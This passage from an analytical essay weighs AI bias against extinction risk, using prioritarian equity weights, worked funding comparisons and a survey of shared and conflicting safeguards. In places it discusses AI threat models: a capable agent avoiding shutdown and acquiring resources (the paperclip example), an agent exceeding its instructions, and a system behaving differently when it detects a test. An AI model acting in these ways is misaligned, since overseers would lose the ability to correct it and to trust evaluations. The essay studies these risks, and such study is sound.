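An equity weight does give a way to choose. It counts harm to worse-off people more heavily than equal harm to others. The moral theory behind it is prioritarianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) expresses as

value of an outcome = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

Here w is each person's lifetime well-being, and g is a curve that always rises but gets flatter as w increases. An extra unit of well-being therefore adds more value when it goes to someone who has little.

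The encyclopedia illustrates this with a parent who must choose where to live. In the suburb, a healthy child would have a well-being of 25 and a sick child 9. In the city, which has better treatment, they would have 20 and 10. The suburb gives the larger total, 34 against 30. If the family moved to the city, the healthy child would lose 5 units and the sick child would gain 1, so the parent should move only if the sick child's unit counts more than five times as much as each unit the healthy child loses.

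Prioritarianism doesn't determine how steeply the weight should rise as well-being falls. If g is a logarithm, a small benefit to someone with a quarter of another person's well-being counts four times as much. Other curves give much larger or smaller weights. Under prioritarianism, there is also nothing good about making the majority worse off just to close a gap.

The weight depends on how well a person's whole life goes, and belonging to a minority does not determine that. Someone from a disadvantaged group in a rich country may still have a better life than a poor farmer elsewhere.

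Priority for the worse off can also apply either to people's prospects before a risk plays out or to their results afterward. Suppose a coin toss will leave one of two people with a well-being of 80 and the other with 20. Each can expect 50 on average, so a planner who weights prospects values this gamble the same as a certain 50 for both. A planner who weights final results prefers the certain 50, because the gamble is sure to leave somebody at 20. Utilitarians object that the second planner would even accept a certain outcome of slightly less than 50 for both, which gives each person worse prospects than the gamble.

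The distinction matters for extinction because weighting prospects gives extra weight to people who are badly off today, while weighting results also gives it to people whose lives an extinction would cut short. A child who died at five would have had very little lifetime well-being, even in a rich family. Greaves and MacAskill have a different reason for thinking their argument still holds under prioritarianism that weights results, which is that the programs they favor reduce the risk of catastrophe.

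### A worked comparison

Suppose one program would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Another program at the same cost would prevent 2,000 harms, each as grave as a death, to a worse-off minority. The extinction program does four times as much good if all harms count equally, so the two programs would be equal if each harm to the minority counted four times as much.

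That calculation gives the weight only to the rival program. Some of the people whom the extinction program saves are badly off too. If a tenth of them are as badly off as the minority, they must get the same weight, w:

8,000 × (0.9 + 0.1 × w) = 2,000 × w

The solution is w = 6, at which both programs score 12,000. If a quarter of the people saved from extinction were equally badly off, no weight could make the rival program win, because the extinction program would save as many badly off people (2,000) plus 6,000 others. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, so a planner who weights lifetime well-being, judged after the event, might well count that many as equally badly off.

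The next table keeps the share at a tenth and changes the probability.

| Cut in extinction risk | Expected present lives saved | Weight at which the programs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | None needed, the rival program is ahead |
| 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 million | 4,000 | 2.25 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 16,000 | 36 |
| 1 in 400,000 | 20,000 | No weight is large enough |

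The equity weight can affect the ranking only if the extinction program cuts the risk by between one in 4 million and one in 400,000, a tenfold range. If the cut is smaller, the rival program ranks higher even when all lives count equally, and if it is larger, the extinction program ranks higher however much weight the worst off receive. Ord's estimate of the danger from AI is a hundred times the one Greaves and MacAskill use, and the effect of a single program is even harder to estimate than the danger. Two people who agree about justice could therefore rank the programs in opposite orders because they estimate the cut in risk differently.

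Counting future people changes the result far more. If there will be 100 trillion future lives, cutting extinction risk by one in a million saves 100 million of them in expectation, while the present-harm program prevents 2,000 harms. If one in 50,000 of those future people would be as badly off as the minority, the extinction program would also save 2,000 people that badly off in expectation, so no extra weight for such people could put the present-harm program ahead. Without any weights, the extinction program would match the present-harm program by cutting the risk by one in 50 billion.

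For someone who counts future people fully, this makes the case for prioritizing extinction risk look overwhelming, but it also makes that case fragile. Nobody can tell a program that lowers the risk by one in 50 billion from one that does nothing, or from one that raises it slightly by speeding up dangerous research. The calculation is based on the assumption that the program lowers the risk. When such a small change can decide the ranking, whether that assumption is correct matters more than the number of future people.

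### From a ranking to a budget

Ranking problems by size doesn't tell a funder where the next dollar should go. For example, Greaves and MacAskill estimate, using a cautious count of future people, that NASA's search for large asteroids saved about 0.05 lives per $100, twice the figure for bed nets. Finding the few still undetected would save about 0.00003 lives per $100. Extinction by asteroid would be as bad as before, but the next $100 would do less than a thousandth as much good because most of the search is finished.

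The same can happen with AI. Suppose a funder has $20 million, and each harm to a badly off person counts double. The first $10 million spent on extinction research saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and the second $10 million saves 3,000. If a tenth of those people are badly off, the scores are 8,800 and 3,300. The first $10 million spent on the minority program prevents 2,000 harms and scores 4,000. The funder should therefore split the money evenly, even though extinction ranks first.

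Greaves and MacAskill call the neglect of long-term projects "crucial" to their argument, and they aren't sure the argument would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best ones. When they wrote, only one major foundation made advanced AI a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on the area. Britain's AI taskforce alone started with more money than that, so the easiest opportunities may be gone, though more capable AI may have created new ones.

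Tractability, or how readily a problem yields to effort, also varies within each field. Changing what the health program's software predicted removed most of its measured bias, but Amsterdam never managed to make its welfare model fair. Brennan notes that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people, and compares this to picking the low apples from many trees. A funder who accepts every premise of the case for prioritizing extinction risk could still fund the health software repair first if it were cheap enough.

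Someone also has to choose the probabilities and weights. Silva and Oduro object that AI companies write their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. Lazar and colleagues want more power for groups that have long warned about AI's harms to society, and ask whether any democratic majority supports building godlike systems at all. Hansson thinks experts should investigate the facts and options but not decide, partly because their calculations leave out losses that are hard to count, such as cultural impoverishment.

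A government could follow that advice by having analysts publish how the answer changes with each assumption, as in the tables above, and letting elected representatives choose the weights. But a majority can outvote a minority, and future people have no vote, so representatives elected by ordinary ballot could neglect both groups.

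## Arguments that the two problems are connected

Some writers think a lot of work could reduce both bias and the risk of extinction, so funders would have to choose between them less often. They argue that both dangers come from the same mistakes, that small harms can build up into a catastrophe, that disasters harm minorities most, or that the same safeguards protect against both.

### Systems that pursue the wrong target

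The software that chose patients by predicting their costs did what its makers trained it to do, and as a result passed over sick Black patients. Many fears about advanced AI involve the same kind of mistake. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) suggests that AI systems may perform best when they pursue something easy to measure, such as a country's economic output, even if people want something else. For example, a polluting industrial policy might raise output without making anyone's life better.

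A more powerful system could do more damage with a bad target. The health software affected only who got a place in a care program, while a system that ran much of an economy could affect everyone's income. Bales adds that the results would be harder to predict, because people have some experience of societies in which humans chase poor targets but none of a society run mainly by AI.

The comparison is much weaker for a system that can plan. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the theory that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might turn it off. The health software did not plan. It gave each patient a score, and changing its target removed most of the measured bias. That repair worked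 because nothing stopped the engineers from making it, so we can learn little from it about how to correct a system that tries to prevent correction.

However, people can also prevent a correction. British police forces got a higher face-matching threshold reversed within a month because it produced fewer leads. Bales describes how this could happen on a much larger scale if companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with rivals, and the people who profit have little reason to intervene. No AI system has to plan a takeover for this to happen. This scenario is a better parallel with present-day bias, but it puts much of the blame on institutions that can't or won't correct a bad target.

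Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, say that hate speech and bomb-making instructions from language models also have a shared cause, the text the models were trained on. But the two problems may need different fixes. A developer could probably delete bomb-making instructions from the training text with little effect on most users. Deleting offensive words is riskier, because the word list that Deas and colleagues studied also removed a large share of documents in African American English.

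### Small harms that add up

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh contrasts this view with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Bostrom had already warned in 2002 that near-term choices could lead to a slow catastrophe, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people might lose influence to AI step by step, quotes his warning. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticize a model of AI risk that leaves out slow mechanisms.

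Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an invented world in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments use AI for mass surveillance and discriminatory profiling. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate.

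For discrimination to help cause such a collapse, several things would have to be true:

1. AI systems discriminate.
2. The discrimination makes people trust institutions less.
3. The lost trust weakens the response to an emergency.
4. The weak response turns the emergency into a permanent collapse.

There is good evidence that some AI systems discriminate. It is plausible that this discrimination reduces trust, but the evidence is thin. The childcare benefits scandal brought down a Dutch government, and Black and Asian people in Britain are more worried about police face recognition than the general population, but neither fact shows how much trust was lost because of AI. Researchers could estimate this better by comparing trust in government between families the Dutch tax office wrongly accused and similar families it did not accuse.

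Emergency measures such as quarantines, masks and vaccination campaigns depend on public cooperation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that conspiracy theories on social media damaged this cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their argument links trust to emergency response, but the evidence is about misinformation, and people who distrust a government because it discriminated against them may behave differently. Bales also notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

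The step from a weak response to permanent collapse has the least support. Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic killed millions without causing a permanent collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that evidence of severe disruption alone does not establish an existential risk, because people might recover even if they never rebuild today's institutions.

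*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that a group of gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, oversimplifies how technology develops within a society, and considers their forecasts "rather unlikely". One reason to doubt these scenarios is that people may respond to early harms before the harms accumulate. For example, several Dutch agencies examined their algorithms after the benefits scandal. Bales also accepts that one harm can reduce another, since a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation.

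Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to find where the dangerous thresholds lie and simulate how the harms would interact, but she sees no inherent reason to think a gradual catastrophe is less plausible than a sudden one. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual harms get less attention because no single event makes them obvious. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence.

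Even someone who accepts the accumulation argument might not give priority to discrimination. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mapped how present-day AI could increase existential risk, and their map doesn't include discrimination. Tension between countries affects five of the six sources of risk they identify, because it could lead to an arms race or a war. The relationship between states and citizens affects only one, the risk of a lasting repressive regime. They call such comparisons speculative. Bales's list of harms also omits discrimination, and he suggests focusing on concentrated power and society's ability to respond to problems.

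The missing evidence could greatly change the estimated benefit of ending AI discrimination. If accumulated harms create a 1% chance of a collapse that kills everyone, and ending AI discrimination would remove a hundredth of that chance, the risk would fall by 0.01 percentage points, saving an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. If discrimination contributes nothing to the risk, ending it would save nobody by preventing a collapse. The available evidence isn't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

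### Disasters that leave survivors

Extinction would kill everyone, but an engineered pandemic or a long power failure would probably leave survivors, and some groups might die at much higher rates than others. In England's first wave of COVID-19, Black African men died at 3.7 times the rate of white British men after adjustment for age, according to the Office for National Statistics. In the second wave, Bangladeshi men had the highest relative rate, five times that of white British men. Differences in location, work, housing and health accounted for much of the excess.

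The same factors would probably matter in a pandemic that someone started with help from AI. A person who can't work from home would again be more exposed. Bales suggests that inequality could also make the response worse. Rich people can use private hospitals and live in gated communities, so the people with the most power to deal with a disaster may be the least affected by it.

The comparison with COVID-19 is much less useful for other disasters. If an AI system set out to kill people and could reach anyone, being able to work from home would offer little protection. Some disasters might even spare certain minorities. A nuclear war would hit the cities of major powers first, and people on remote islands might have a better chance of surviving. The pandemic is also a poor guide to which minority would suffer most, since the worst-affected group in England changed within a year.

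There is also a mathematical limit on how unequal a very large disaster can be. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and a disaster kills a share D of everyone, where D is more than 10%. The ratio between the groups' death rates is highest if the whole minority dies, in which case

highest ratio = 0.9 / (D − 0.1)

If a minority makes up 10% of the population and a disaster kills 20% of the population, the minority's death rate can be up to nine times the majority's. The limit falls to 2.25 times if the disaster kills half the population, and to 1.125 times if it kills 90%. The ratio must therefore approach 1 as a disaster approaches extinction.

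Equal death rates can have unequal consequences. If 90% of every group died, a nation of 50 million would have 5 million survivors, while a people of 5,000 would have 500, perhaps too few to keep their language alive. A disaster can also devastate one people and leave most others unharmed, as the violence against the Rohingya did.

Higher death rates among minorities give them an extra reason to want such disasters prevented, and anyone who uses equity weights would count many of those deaths more heavily. The unequal risk also gives emergency planners a reason to decide in advance how vaccines and electricity will reach the people most at risk. But it doesn't follow that fixing a biased hiring model would make a disaster less likely.

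### Safeguards against both dangers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers study many of the same problems. Researchers in both fields study models that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, undisclosed training data, weak regulation and malicious use. They also develop audits, privacy protections and ways to teach AI systems human values. One of the two authors sorted the papers they reviewed by title and abstract, and nobody independently checked the sorting. This overlap does not show that a solution from one field would work in the other.

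Some safeguards, such as testing by subgroup, can serve both purposes. A developer who finds and repairs a safeguard that fails in Khmer protects both Khmer speakers and people elsewhere whom an attacker could harm with the model's answers.

Incident reports that recorded the language of a conversation and the groups affected could similarly help a developer notice both a biased product and a safeguard that people had learned to evade. Outside auditors can look for problems that a company or police force would rather not publicize. Monitoring after release matters because a system can fail for years without anyone noticing, as the Dutch reoffending tool with swapped formulas did. The same monitoring could reveal that an AI agent had started to exceed its instructions.

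These safeguards work better against common failures than against rare ones. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest plausible failure rate as

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.1%. That precision may be enough to compare how often a hiring model rejects two groups. An auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure to rule out a disastrous action that happens more than once in a million uses. Even those tests could mislead if the system behaved differently when it detected a test. Incident reports can help people learn from near misses, but no one would be left to learn from an extinction.

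Researchers have also done little to combine the two kinds of work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified only 59 papers as substantially engaging with both fields and bringing their concerns together. None of the 59 addressed robustness, which includes resistance to deliberate attacks, whereas about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field addressed it. Of the 59, 13 of the 38 safety papers but only one of the 21 ethics papers discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, so cooperation depends on a few people.

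### Safeguards that conflict

A safeguard against one danger can make the other worse. Toxicity filters can silence people who write in African American English, and stricter monitoring could wrongly report more of them. If a company required a passport before its chatbot would answer advanced biology questions, it might stop some would-be attackers, but it would also shut out stateless people, including many Rohingya.

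The dispute over open models is harder to settle. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), speakers of a neglected language can adapt the model themselves and keep using it even if the company changes its policies. But other people can remove the model's safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers combining the two fields often discuss this problem, but technical solutions are still missing.

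Privacy can conflict with safety too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either one alone. Testing for bias can also conflict with privacy, because an auditor may need to know people's ethnicity or religion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how safeguards from the two fields interact and who is harmed when they conflict. A developer could start by counting, for each group, the attacks a new filter stops and the harmless messages it blocks.

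### Whether preventing bias is part of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By this definition, work on biased medical software and work on extinction are both safety research. They reject two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems and one that limits it to the methods of safety engineering.

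They first argue that a definition of AI safety should explain what the field's main projects have in common. Much safety research tests existing models or tries to work out what happens inside them, using methods that don't depend on how large the harm is. Limiting the field to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude some of this research, and limiting it to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

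Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second argument is that a broad field would prevent more harm. It could choose projects purely by how much harm they were likely to prevent, while a narrow field would rule out some good projects from the start. They also worry that companies could use a narrow definition to advertise their commitment to safety while resisting effective regulation. They want the two kinds of research to appear at the same conferences, and AI companies to stop having separate ethics and safety teams.

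The definition would not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on whether anyone has a right to the power that AI gives them, and they see accountability mainly as a matter of justice for people already harmed. An engineer trying to prevent wrongful arrests would therefore be doing AI safety work, but a lawyer seeking compensation for one would mostly be working outside the field.

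A natural objection is that a broad field might neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. That is true if funders can tell which projects prevent the most harm. But as the comparison of two programs in the last section showed, which program prevents more harm can depend on a tiny change in risk that nobody can measure. Real funders might instead favor work on present harms because its results are easier to count, or work on extinction because extinction frightens them more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that a broad field would do better than a narrow one if its judgment were perfect, but it is much harder to show this for a real field.

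There is also a practical argument for keeping the field narrow. Roytburg and Miller describe the complaint that engineers can find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" too vague to act on. A team with one clear task is easier to staff and to judge. Air accident investigators, for example, don't handle discrimination against passengers, and few people would want them to.

The complaint about vagueness is weaker for bias than for justice in general, because engineers can measure a gap in error rates and train a model to reduce it, as Sagawa and colleagues did with worst-group training. A narrow safety field also works only if somebody else does the work it leaves out. When Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias, for example, the government left part of that work to a program with far less money.

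An institution can work on both problems while treating them as separate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that regulators have to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and that a coordinated approach would reduce inefficient specialization. For example, a regulator could run a single system for audits and incident reports but keep separate teams and protected budgets for discrimination and catastrophic risk. That way, it would not have to decide which danger matters more every time it hired an auditor.
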